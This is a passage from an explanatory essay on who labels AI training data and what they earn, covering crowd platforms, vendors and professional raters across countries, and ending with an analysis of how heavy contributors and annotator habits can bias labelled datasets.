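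Workers in different countries were not in practice offered the same pay. Ross and colleagues found that Indian workers reported earning $1.58 an hour in November 2009 and Americans $2.30, and suggested that country limits on the best-paid tasks might explain the difference. Hara, Milland and colleagues (2019) later found a wider gap in *Worker demographics and earnings on amazon mechanical turk*, which combined work logs with a survey and put average earnings at $3.01 an hour for Americans and $1.41 for Indians. Differences in experience, speed and language could also contribute to both gaps, so neither gap measures the effect of the country limits alone.

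The kind of task affected pay more than its location rule did. In the 2014–2017 log, a group of tasks that included sorting images into categories and rating pictures paid a median of $8.94 an hour. Another group, which included photo tagging, image description and transcription, paid a median of $1.26. A worker who regularly got to tasks in the first group early could earn more than the American minimum wage, while most people on the platform earned about $2 an hour.

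The hour when a requester posted a job could change the mix of nationalities. In Difallah and colleagues' survey, Americans made up about 45% of the workers at 10:00 UTC, when it was night in most of the United States and afternoon in India, and about 90% at midnight UTC. If a job was finished within an hour or two, its workers could therefore be about half American or almost all American for the same pay, depending on when it was posted.

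### Why Americans worked for $2 an hour

Restrictions on foreigners do not explain why so many Americans accepted such low pay. Most of them probably would not have worked a minimum-wage job instead. In the Pew survey, 53% of American workers said the platform provided "very little" of their income. The median worker in Hara and colleagues' log spent about six hours on tasks and earned $11.90 in total.

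A paid job usually has shifts and a fixed workplace, and often requires an employer to hire you, but people could work on Mechanical Turk for half an hour while a child slept. Ipeirotis thought that parents at home and people with too little work helped to explain why most American workers on the site were women. For someone with a free evening and no other way to earn money in that time, the reservation wage (the lowest pay they would accept) may be close to zero, even where wages are high.

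Workers' reasons for doing crowd work differed by country. Ipeirotis found that Americans mostly treated it as a secondary source of income, while many more Indians called it a primary one and very few Indians did it to kill time. More than 55% of the Indian workers reported a household income below $10,000 a year. Ross and colleagues found that about 27% of Indians sometimes or always needed the money to make ends meet, compared with about 14% of Americans. Indian workers, for whom low local wages made the pay attractive, therefore depended on it more, though there were fewer of them than Americans.

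Indian workers on Mechanical Turk earned an average of $1.58 an hour. India's national wage floor at the end of 2009 was 100 rupees a day, or about $2.15, so they made nearly three-quarters of a day's minimum in an hour. Ross and colleagues wrote that the Indian average was only about 75% of the Indian minimum wage, which would make the Indians' choice as puzzling as the Americans', but they appear to have compared an hourly wage with a daily one.

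Pay also seems to have influenced which Americans joined. In Difallah and colleagues' survey, American workers had a median household income of about $47,000, compared with $57,000 nationally, and only 12.5% of their households earned more than $100,000, compared with 26.5% nationally. The workers were younger than the population, which may explain some of the gap, but its direction fits the economic argument. The lowest wage people will accept varies a great deal within a rich country, so a platform that needs 100,000 people can find most of them among the Americans willing to work for the least.

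### How strongly does the supply of workers respond to pay?

*The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (Horton and Chilton, 2010) estimated that the median reservation wage (the lowest pay a worker will accept) on Mechanical Turk was $1.38 an hour. At that wage, a 1% rise in pay would bring in about 0.43% more workers (an elasticity of 0.43).

Reservation wages in their sample were roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the wages followed a bell curve and a minority held out for much more than the median. For an exact log-normal curve, the median and the elasticity at the median are enough to work out the rest:

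elasticity at the median = 0.798 / *s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithms

An elasticity of 0.43 gives an *s* of about 1.86. On that curve, about 58% of the sample would work for $2 an hour and 81% for $7.25. Raising the wage to more than 3.5 times its level would therefore increase the number of willing workers by only about 40%.

Horton and Chilton's median reservation wage of $1.38 an hour is an unreliable estimate. *The Online Laboratory* describes an experiment in which workers answered some questions and copied out a paragraph of text for 30 cents. The researchers then offered different people different pay for further work. More people accepted when the pay was higher, as the theory predicts, but the median reservation wage was 14 cents an hour, a tenth of Horton and Chilton's figure. A person's reservation wage seems to depend heavily on the task and the moment.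 Horton later wrote, in *Performative economics, or how my paper is used in wage negotiations*, that the $1.38 had been almost an afterthought and rested on strong assumptions and a very unusual task.

Some workers also did not respond to the hourly rate as the simple theory assumes. Horton and Chilton found "target earners", who cared about how close they were to an earnings goal as well as the wage, and who liked to finish on amounts divisible by five. Higher pay per task can make these workers stop sooner, because they reach their goal with fewer tasks. A pay rise could therefore attract more people while leading some existing workers to do less.

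Later estimates of the response to pay were even lower. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) combined a large collection of task listings with data from five experiments that had assigned pay at random. Both sources gave an elasticity of around 0.1, so a requester who raised pay by 10% would get only about 1% more labour. This elasticity measures the labour supplied to a single requester, and in a competitive market it should be very high, because workers could leave for a requester who paid slightly more. The low estimate means requesters could pay less without losing many workers, a power economists call monopsony.

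Pay could have affected nationality even if the elasticity is low, because the experiments measured how people already on the platform reacted to a change in the price of a task. Which countries workers come from depends mainly on who opened an account earlier, a decision people make over months or years based on what they expect to earn. The estimates do suggest that a requester could not change the mix of workers much by adding a few cents. Similarly, Pew's researchers varied the reward for their survey to see whether it changed who answered, and found only minor demographic differences. Their respondents were all American, however, so the experiment could not detect a change in the mix of countries.

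### When workers set their own price

Requesters set the price on Mechanical Turk, so if the lowest wage workers will accept differs between countries, the difference could show up only in who took the work. It is directly visible on freelance sites, where workers post the hourly wage they want. *The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues, 2023) uses 100,023 public profiles collected from one of the largest such sites in 2019 and 2020. The jobs ranged from accounting to web development, and the median asking wage was $18 an hour, so these freelancers were far better paid than the typical labeller on Mechanical Turk.

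Indian freelancers asked for about a third of what Americans asked. Across countries, the elasticity of wages to income per person was 0.22, so freelancers in a country with a tenth of American income per person would ask for about 40% less than Americans. Relative to local incomes, their pay would still be about six times as high as Americans' pay, which gives them a much stronger reason to seek the work.

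Brinatti and colleagues tested whether freelancers from richer countries earn more simply because clients value their work more highly. When they compared workers with similar test scores, experience and occupations, the link between wages and local income remained. They also followed wages as exchange rates moved, because a currency's fall against the dollar lowers the dollar value of local pay without changing freelancers' skills. A 10% fall lowered freelancers' dollar wages by about 2%, and so raised their earnings in local currency by about 8%. The drop in dollar wages suggests that workers do compare remote jobs with local ones, and the rise in local earnings suggests that a falling currency makes dollar work considerably more attractive.

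The same site is a useful comparison with Mechanical Turk because it was open to workers worldwide. About 20% of its freelancers were in India, 17% in the United States and 12% in the Philippines, followed by Pakistan and Ukraine with about 6% each. The Philippines supplied about twice as many workers per person as the United States. On Mechanical Turk, where Filipinos made up 0.35% of the workers, the United States supplied about 70 times as many workers per person as the Philippines.

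Knowledge of English cannot explain the reversal, since English is an official language in the Philippines and freelancers need it too. Differences in the type of work may explain some of it, because a web developer's wage is worth more effort than the pay for a five-cent task. But low pay should have put off Americans more than Filipinos, so the contrast is even harder to explain by wages. The more likely reason is that Filipinos could join the freelance site and get paid in money, while Mechanical Turk paid them in gift cards, shut them out for several years and had tasks open only to Americans.

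### Venezuela

Venezuela, whose economy collapsed, provides the strongest case that pay affects where crowd workers come from. Around 2019, the researcher Florian Schmidt used web-traffic data to see where visitors to data-work platforms came from. Like earlier studies of online freelancing, he found many in countries with large outsourcing industries, such as India and the Philippines. But a great deal of traffic also came from Venezuela, and at first nobody knew why. The sociologist Julián Posada, who recalls the episode in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), chose Venezuela for his doctoral research as a result.

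Posada interviewed Venezuelan workers remotely during the pandemic and published a book on them, *Platform Extractivism*, in October 2026. According to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026), whole communities depended on data work during Venezuela's hyperinflation, and some of it paid as little as 50 cents an hour. Most workers did not know which company they worked for or what the data was for.

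Fifty cents an hour is less than the Nairobi minimum wage in the example above, and about a quarter of what the median worker earned on Mechanical Turk. But Venezuela's minimum wage in 2020 and 2021 was worth only a few dollars a month, so a labeller could earn as much in one long day as in a month at a minimum-wage job. Pay in dollars also held its value as the bolívar fell.

Venezuela is better evidence than a comparison between rich and poor countries, which differ in language, schooling and much else. Venezuelans had roughly the same schooling and spoke the same language before and after the collapse, but what they could earn from other work fell dramatically. However, web traffic counts visits, and someone who checks a site for tasks twenty times a day may label very little. The pandemic had also closed many local workplaces at the time of Posada's interviews, so the collapse may not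 be the only reason people joined. Comparing monthly sign-ups with local wages would show how closely people's decisions to join followed the collapse.

Low local wages alone would not have been enough to draw people into crowd work, because a labeller also needs a computer, electricity, an internet connection and a way to receive money from abroad. This may be why Venezuela stood out in the traffic data while many poorer countries did not.

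Datasets that list their labellers' countries could show how widely AI models were trained on Venezuelan workers' labels. One possible example is Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues' 2018 collection of abusive tweets, but it is unconfirmed that Venezuelans did most of the labelling.

Venezuelans never became a large group on Mechanical Turk. In the 2015–2017 survey they made up about 0.3% of workers, ranking between the Philippines and Germany. Germany has nearly three times Venezuela's population, so Venezuela supplied roughly three times as many workers per person. Neither country is mainly English-speaking, and Amazon's rules treated both as foreign, so the difference is about what we would expect from the pay argument. But the United States supplied more than 20 times as many workers per person as Venezuela.

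Pay therefore seems to influence who joins among people who face similar rules, but the rules had a much larger effect on which countries Mechanical Turk's workers came from. The price per label would be less useful for predicting where a project's labellers live than where the platform recruits, which tasks it opens to foreigners and how it pays them. Once those are known, local wages also help, especially where they have recently collapsed.

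## Who labels AI training data now?

On Mechanical Turk, everyone who was allowed to take a task earned the same for it. AI developers now buy labels in several markets with very different pay. A Kenyan who outlines objects in photographs may earn a few dollars a day. An American who rates chatbot answers typically earns about $15 an hour, and recruiters have offered lawyers $400 an hour to help train models.

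Nobody seems to have counted the whole workforce, and counting workers would give a different answer from adding up their pay. Mercor, a data vendor that recruits professionals, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The same money would pay a million people in Nairobi $4 a day each. Most labellers could therefore live in poor countries while most of the money goes to professionals elsewhere. Neither the number of workers nor their pay would show who produced most of the labels, because tagging a photograph can take seconds and writing a test for a legal chatbot can take hours.

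### Labelling in low-wage countries

The sociologist Antonio Casilli interviewed online data workers from 30 countries for a book and found that most labellers live in low-wage countries. They are generally between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), from the news agency AFP, reports these findings and the industry's growth in America and Europe, where pay is much higher. Interviews are good for learning about working conditions but cannot establish each country's share of the workforce.

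In Kenya, some labellers work for outsourcing companies and others take tasks from platforms. Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi, has had contracts with Meta and OpenAI. Koebler (2026) writes in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that nearly everyone he spoke to in Kenya had labelled data or moderated content, or knew someone who had. The work often pays a few dollars a day.

That daily figure may be no better than the legal minimum, which in mid-2022 was about $4.80 for an eight-hour day for a general labourer in Nairobi. If labelling attracts Kenyans because it pays more than local jobs, the gap should be wider. This may partly be because a daily figure doesn't show how many hours people worked. Someone who finds only two hours of tasks and earns $3 makes well above the minimum hourly rate. For many Kenyans, the alternative to labelling is also informal work or no work,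 rather than a minimum-wage job. Casilli's finding that labellers earn little for their education also suggests that they lack better options, since people with good alternatives would presumably leave.

Pay per task is even harder to interpret. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five labelling platforms from her home in Medellín, Colombia, told AFP that she earns between 5 and 25 cents a task. If the next task is always ready, that is $3 to $15 an hour for one-minute tasks and 30 cents to $1.50 an hour for ten-minute tasks.

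The AFP report in Dawn also puts pay at Remotasks, a subsidiary of the vendor Scale AI, at around one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates are at or above the minimum wage in every country where it operates. The two accounts cannot both describe normal pay. But workers may not discover how long a task takes until they have started, so the one-cent tasks could be badly priced ones that few people would knowingly have accepted. In that case, workers joined the platform for the pay they expected, which differed from what they received.

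For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months between May 2024 and August 2025 with platform workers in Dhaka and Jashore, Bangladesh. They interviewed 34 people, 15 of whom had done data annotation. The median age was 27, and only eight had a university degree. Some rented computers in cyber cafés by the shift and learned from video tutorials in languages they barely knew. In low-income communities, many regarded platform work as a prestigious technology job. Prestige matters to the economic argument because it can make people accept lower pay than they would want for other work.

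Rahman and Sultana recruited participants through training centres, charities, flyers and referrals, so their group does not represent all Bangladeshi labellers. But it shows that small-task platforms and freelance sites draw on the same people. Twenty-four of the 34 used Upwork, the freelance site where OpenAI found some of the contractors for InstructGPT.

India and the Philippines supplied nearly a third of the workers on the freelance site that Brinatti and colleagues studied, but the site covers every kind of remote work, so this share is better evidence of where a vendor could easily recruit than of where labellers live. Outsourced data work in India also includes supervising AI systems while they run. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union Communications Workers of America, cites press coverage of hundreds of Indian workers who remotely kept the checkout running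 at Amazon's Go stores.

### Chatbot and search rating in the United States

The union mainly studied American workers. With the advocacy group TechEquity, it surveyed 160 who train, test or check AI systems for large technology companies, usually through a contractor. One worker it interviewed rated the quality of Google's search results. The median survey respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year.

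The hourly rate overstates what many of them earn for their time. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. For the median worker, three unpaid hours a week would reduce $15 an hour to about $13.60. A quarter waited more than eight hours a week, which, if unpaid, would reduce the median worker's rate to below $11.80.

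A union that wants to organise these workers probably reaches dissatisfied ones more easily, so median pay for all American raters may be higher. The Communications Workers of America concludes that the industry is driving a race to the bottom in rich and poor countries alike. The survey supports this for insecurity and unpaid waiting, but not for wages, since one hour at $15 pays as much as the Kenyan labellers Koebler describes earn in several days.

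American raters also earn far more than the $2 an hour that was typical on Mechanical Turk, though many still lack good alternatives. Of those surveyed, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and 25% relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes.

Labelling can be hard to distinguish from professional work. Journalists have taken jobs judging whether a model's text is clear, accurate and well structured. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes this as editorial work. One of the journalists worked for Meta. A vendor might advertise the same task as general rating or as expert evaluation, and offer different pay for each.

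### Professionals

Mercor began in 2023 as a jobs platform that matched engineers abroad with technology companies. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been clients. The journalist Josh Dzieza described the company in "You Could Be Next", an article for The Verge and New York magazine excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) linked to the article on 10 March. A Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), appeared in October, when its figures were already at least seven months old.

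The labelling vendor Mercor said that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week. Another vendor, Scale AI, claimed to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, but beSpacific's quotation of the claim does not include how many were working. Scale AI's figure may include everyone who ever signed up, as Amazon's figure of 500,000 Mechanical Turk workers probably did.

Mercor paid out over $1.5 million a day in November 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, and more than $4 million a day by August 2026. If 30,000 people a week share the August payments, they average about $930 each a week, which is roughly ten hours' work at $90 an hour. Most of them probably work part-time or intermittently. Some are bankers, consultants or other professionals who do it alongside a regular job.

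Headline rates are much higher than the average can be. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for civil rights attorneys, and bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 an hour or more. If everyone at Mercor earned $400 an hour, $4 million a day would pay for only 20 minutes of work from each of 30,000 people.

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a broader view of what vendors offer. The job board collects vacancies from the vendors' own sites, and on 4 December 2026 it had 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. It calculates the median rate at each vendor, wherever the vendor hires:

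| Kind of role | Highest vendor median | Lowest vendor median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |
| Any role in English | $160 (Alignerr) | $12 (OpenTrain AI) |

These are advertised rates, not earnings, and a vacancy may be for one person or hundreds. The categories are also broad, so a role in medicine could be for a surgeon or a nursing assistant. Even so, the $400 offered to civil rights attorneys is nearly three times the highest vendor median for law.

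Differences between countries explain less of this spread than one might expect. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying vendor typically offers 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work, compared with 3.8 times among all roles. Geography matters more in some fields. In a combined category of law, medicine and finance, the gap is 12.5-fold for roles open to US residents and 25-fold worldwide. AITraining.jobs attributes the worldwide figure partly to vendors hiring in different countries.

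Many professionals write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain, rather than choosing between two answers. Others grade those rubrics, use them to mark a chatbot's answers, or write an ideal answer and explain each step towards it. Developers adopted rubrics because there is no automatic test for a financial analysis, as there is for whether a program runs. A rubric provides a test based on the standards of whoever wrote it.

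Some projects simulate whole workplaces. Teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants receive email accounts and calendars and produce a hundred or more documents for an invented business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. Another team then uses the documents to write problems that a model will fail to solve. According to 凤凰网, managers refer to the customer only as "the client", and workers who find out who it is must not tell anyone, even colleagues. One Mercor agreement also lets workers describe their work only in general terms. A labeller may therefore not know which model they helped to train, so outsiders cannot reconstruct a model's workforce from interviews alone.

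### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic published more about their labellers in 2022 than leading developers generally have since. OpenAI sent its InstructGPT contractors an anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. Of the respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with 5% each for Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean.

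These percentages work out only if 18 people answered, so one respondent probably skipped the question. There were apparently four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the other seven countries. The true Filipino share could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the remaining 22 or so contractors was Filipino, to 65%, if all of them were. The table shows that the team was international, but it is not reliable enough to rank countries. OpenAI had surveyed 21 labellers for an earlier project on summarising text, so its two surveys cover 40 responses, though the same person could have answered both.

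OpenAI described the InstructGPT team as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. Only seven of the 18 were American or Filipino, so the description is accurate only if Bangladesh, a South Asian country, is counted as Southeast Asian. Ten of the 19 respondents gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, but the table lists only four people with a nationality from that region, all Filipino. The respondents may also have counted Bangladesh as Southeast Asian.

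Seventeen of the 19 labellers surveyed had a degree, compared with eight of the 34 workers whom Rahman and Sultana interviewed. A Bangladeshi on the InstructGPT project may therefore have had little in common with a typical platform worker in Dhaka, a difference that a table of nationalities cannot show. Seventeen also agreed that their pay was fair, and nobody disagreed. A single rate high enough for the Americans could have satisfied people in all ten countries, but OpenAI did not publish the rates in its survey results.

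Anthropic made the opposite choice in the same year and used only workers based in the United States for its project on helpful and harmless chatbots. Both companies wanted people to judge a chatbot's answers in English. One team was mostly foreign and the other American because the companies chose to recruit in different places. Since the tasks were so similar, local wages cannot explain the difference.

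Chalkidis found that developers disclose little in their later documents about who their labellers are, and had no relevant document to examine for Google's Gemini 2. Chalkidis argues that companies' silence about how they now collect human feedback hides the labour behind the models.

A company can comply with the European Union's and California's laws on training data disclosure without publishing who its labellers were, where they lived or what they earned. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. They must also document where their data came from and how they selected and cleaned it, and give this to regulators on request, but they need not publish it. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including the types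 of labels.

### Where the pay prediction holds

Labelling should attract the most people where local alternatives are worst, assuming people in different countries can take the same task for the same pay.

Small tasks on open platforms come closest to this. A rate of a few cents interests Fuentes in Medellín and people who rent computers in Dhaka, but would interest few Americans with a regular job. Casilli's finding that most labellers live in low-wage countries also fits. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because no one has published the number of labellers per English speaker, or per person with a computer, for these countries. Those comparisons showed that Mechanical Turk's workforce was far more American than its pay implied.

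Outsourcing companies also concentrate their offices where wages are low, but for a different reason. A company that opens an office in Nairobi chooses the country before any worker compares wages, and it saves money by hiring there even if Kenyans are no keener on the work than anyone else. Scale AI's statement about minimum wages suggests that vendors can do something similar online by setting a separate rate for each country. If every country's rate were just above its own minimum wage, the work would be about equally attractive everywhere, and the mix of nationalities would mostly reflect the vendor's hiring plan.

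The two mechanisms respond differently when a developer spends more. On an open platform with one price, a higher rate should attract people from richer countries. A vendor with an office in Nairobi could use a bigger budget to hire more Kenyans, pay the same staff more or increase its profit, so the labellers' nationality need not change.

General rating work in the United States contradicts the prediction, at least between countries. Many Kenyans, Indians and Filipinos read English well and would probably judge chatbot answers for much less than $15 an hour. Employers may pay more for Americans because they want to know what American users like, or because a search result is easier to judge for someone who knows the place. OpenAI tried to handle such problems through its guidelines, which told the people evaluating InstructGPT not to assume that "football" meant the American game or that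 "the president" meant the American one. A developer that wants local judgement has to pay local wages, unless it trusts its guidelines enough to recruit elsewhere.

Within the United States, the prediction about pay seems to hold. The raters the union surveyed often had little money and too few hours of work, much like the Americans who accepted $2 an hour on Mechanical Turk.

Pay can attract only those professionals who have the required credentials. A listing on AITraining.jobs, *Geophysics Expert*, offers $80 to $90 an hour through Mercor for someone who can review data from mineral exploration. It is open to people in most countries, so a geophysicist in a low-wage country has far more reason to apply than one in Texas. The listing is a better test of the prediction than most work for American vendors, but the result would depend on how many geophysicists each country has and whom Mercor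 accepts. Other vacancies exclude most of the world, whatever they pay. One advertisement sought experts in North American teenage humour who could explain its slang and social norms.

High rates do attract people with better alternatives, as the prediction requires, but vendors mostly decide what kind of worker they want first and then set the rate to match. For example, they offer a lawyer's rate because they want lawyers. Nobody has shown what would happen if they offered $400 an hour for tagging photographs.

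Which professionals accept labelling work does appear to depend on what other work they can get. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers that also recruits labellers, found in August 2025 that vacancies had fallen by more than 16% in a year and that each one received 26% more applications. Dzieza's main subject, a content marketer he calls Katya, had lost her work to AI before she joined Mercor. She later accepted a project that paid $8 an hour less than a nearly identical earlier one. Almost every worker Dzieza interviewed had seen pay fall or demands rise during a project, according to 凤凰网, and new recruits replaced those who could not keep up. Vendors could hardly cut pay or raise demands like this if workers had equally good offers elsewhere.

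Security and employment rules can also restrict who gets the work, whatever pay people would accept. Scale AI's clients include the US Defense Department, and most foreigners are probably barred from working on military data. Mercor made Katya agree to a background check and install monitoring software before she could start. OpenAI said that it could not legally choose contractors by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. A developer that wanted a particular mix of labellers might therefore have to select for it indirectly.

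### When the recorded country is wrong

A labeller's recorded country can mislead even when everyone reports honestly. Fuentes is Venezuelan, but a platform that records where she works would count her as Colombian. OpenAI's survey asked about nationality, while Anthropic selected by location, so the two would classify her differently. Her location matters more for pay because it determines the jobs open to her, but the country where she grew up may matter more for her opinions.

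Other workers hide their location. Rahman and Sultana found Bangladeshis who posed as freelancers in the United States by using borrowed identity documents and a VPN, which makes an internet connection appear to come from another country. This was one of several ways they coped with a market they felt treated them unfairly.

The practice supports the economic argument, but it also makes the records unreliable. People in Dhaka would take this trouble only if the work open to Americans were worth much more to them than the work they could get under their own names. A rule that reserves tasks for Americans therefore does not always keep foreigners out, and for some it only adds the cost and risk of using a false identity.

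An ethnography of 34 people cannot show how common disguised accounts are. The participants did all kinds of freelance work, and Rahman and Sultana do not estimate how many AI labels came from such accounts. Still, records are likely to overstate the American share, because Bangladeshis have more reason to appear American than Americans have to appear Bangladeshi.

If even a few labellers disguise their location, the figures for poorer countries could be badly distorted. Suppose a project has 1,000 labellers, of whom 800 appear to be in the United States and 20 in Bangladesh. If 5% of the apparent Americans are really in Bangladesh, the American count falls only from 800 to 760, but the Bangladeshi count triples from 20 to 60. A researcher comparing the two countries' labels would then have an American group that is 5% Bangladeshi and a Bangladeshi group that includes only a third of the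 project's labellers there.

The risk is greatest when a project accepts only Americans, because foreigners then gain most from pretending to be American. On-camera interviews and background checks make this harder, and vendors that sell expensive expertise have a strong incentive to use them. These checks can confirm who opened an account, but someone else may do the work later. Monitoring software may not detect the switch, since it records activity on the computer and not necessarily who is using it. Account records also give the wrong number of labellers if several people share an account or one person uses several.

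## Do a few heavy contributors bias a dataset?

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) report in *WebGPT* that five of OpenAI's 56 contractors supplied about half of the data. If those five happened to be strict judges, the data would be skewed towards strict judgements, and another month of their work would not correct it. Concentration makes this kind of chance bias more likely, but it doesn't predict whether the busiest labellers are strict or lenient.

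### The arithmetic of uneven work

Suppose labellers rate chatbot answers for rudeness out of 100. A labeller's offset is the difference between their average rating and the average that the whole crowd of potential labellers would give the same answers. Someone with an offset of +8 rates answers as eight points ruder than the crowd does. If everyone gets a similar mix of answers, the dataset's own offset, *B*, is the average of the labellers' offsets, weighted by their shares of the work:

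*B* = *s*₁*o*₁ + *s*₂*o*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*o*ₙ, where *s*₁ is the first labeller's share, *o*₁ is that labeller's offset, and so on

Assume for now that shares have nothing to do with offsets, so strict people are no more likely than lenient ones to do a lot of the work. Over many imaginary teams, *B* would then average zero, but any one team could land some way above or below it. Multiplying an offset by a share *s* multiplies its variance by *s*², and the variances of independent offsets add up. If *V* is the variance of offsets in the crowd, then

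variance of *B* = *V* × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²) = *V* / *N*(effective)

If labellers' offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points, *V* is 100. WebGPT's effective number of labellers was at most about 18, so the average for a team with the same shares would typically differ from the crowd's average by at least 2.4 points. If the 56 contractors had shared the work equally, the typical difference would have been 1.3 points.

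Collecting more labels from the same people hardly makes the dataset's average more accurate. A person's ratings also vary for passing reasons such as tiredness or distraction, but this noise averages out over many ratings. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 20 points, twice that of the offsets, and the team supplies 20,000 ratings. The noise then adds 400 / 20,000 = 0.02 to the variance of the dataset's average, compared with 5.6 from the offsets. Doubling the number of ratings from the same team would cut the typical miss only from 2.361 points to 2.359.

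The 10 and the 20 are invented, and real projects rarely measure them. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separated stable personal differences from passing noise in a dataset where four people judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs. Their model estimates that a typical labeller has an 18% chance of departing from the consensus on a typical pair. That rises to 23% for a labeller one standard deviation more error-prone than average, and falls to 14% for one who is one standard deviation less error-prone. The sentences mattered more, with a range of 10% to 32%.

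Two months after the original labelling, the same four people reviewed the answers without being told who had given them. When Chew and colleagues counted only cases where labellers rejected their own earlier answers as mistakes, nearly all of the measurable variation was between labellers rather than between sentences. Four people are far too few to estimate how much people in general vary. The variation is also in how often people make mistakes, and those mistakes need not push the labels in one direction.

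A dataset's effective number of labellers can overstate how many people labelled one part of it. For *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 people labelled Icelandic blog comments for sentiment, emotions and several other qualities. They averaged 113.7 labels each, but the median was 27.5, and fewer people went on to the later tasks. *Hotter and Colder* warns of possible annotator bias in the tasks that received fewer labels.

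So far the dataset's offset has been a matter of luck. It becomes predictable if heavy contributors differ from everyone else. Compare the dataset's average with the average it would have if each labeller counted once. The difference is exactly

shift = *N* × covariance of share and offset, where *N* is the number of labellers

The covariance is positive if people with large shares tend to have high offsets and negative if they tend to have low ones. The formula multiplies it by *N* because the average share is only 1/*N*, which makes the covariance tiny in a large team. If the labellers fall into a busy group and an occasional group, with equal shares inside each, the formula reduces to

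shift = (busy group's share of the work − its share of the people) × the gap between the groups' average offsets

WebGPT's five busiest contractors were 9% of the people and did about 50% of the work. If they had been six points stricter than the others, they would have shifted the dataset's average by (0.50 − 0.09) × 6, or about 2.5 points, towards strictness, compared with an equal split of the work. If they had been six points more lenient, the same shares would have shifted it about 2.5 points towards leniency.

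A larger crowd reduces chance error but doesn't prevent the shift that occurs when the busiest workers rate differently from the rest. In the Visual Genome description job, the busiest fifth of workers did 91.8% of the work, and the effective number of workers was at most about 320. If those workers had been rating rudeness, chance would typically have moved the average by only 0.6 points or a little more. A six-point gap between the busiest fifth and the rest would have moved it by 4.3 points.

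Theoretical work can leave out the covariance between an annotator's share of the work and the way they judge. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models RLHF with an annotator chosen uniformly at random for each query, so everyone can expect an equal share. In a real project, pay per task favours fast workers, and requesters keep the people whose work they like. Either could produce that covariance.

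### Do models learn the labeller?

A labeller's average rating misses some of what a model can learn from them. Someone whose ratings are typical may still have habits of wording, and if those habits correlate with the right answers, a model can use them as a shortcut. For example, if a question writer always made the correct option the longest, a model would learn to pick long options.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for such effects in three datasets of text written by workers. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote others that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA, they wrote multiple-choice questions based on a science fact, and for CommonsenseQA they wrote questions about everyday concepts.

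The researchers first trained BERT, a leading language model at the time, with and without a code in each example identifying its writer. Accuracy was higher with the codes on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). Knowing who wrote a question should not help a model that has learned only the subject matter. The researchers then trained BERT to identify the five most productive writers from the text alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA writers but below 0.5 for the MNLI writers.

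In their most important test, Geva and colleagues tested BERT on examples written by groups of five minor contributors, none of whose work was in the training data. They compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size, where the same person's examples appear in both the training data and the test data.

| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
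| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share of the five busiest | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Effective number of writers, at most | 12 | 10 | 67 |
| Accuracy gain from the writer's code, in points | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Change in accuracy with unseen writers, in points (five groups) | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups of new writers. BERT scored 52% in the ordinary test, and guessing among four options would score 25%, so these losses removed roughly half or more of its advantage over guessing. Each group had at most about 130 test questions, so any single figure is imprecise.

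Geva and colleagues tested whether BERT scored lower on writers absent from its training data because their questions were harder. They took the five busiest writers one at a time, held out each one's examples, and then moved between 10% and 30% of them into the training data while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few samples should have made little difference if the questions were merely hard, so the low scores in those two datasets came mostly from a lack of training examples by that writer. In MNLI, accuracy barely changed.

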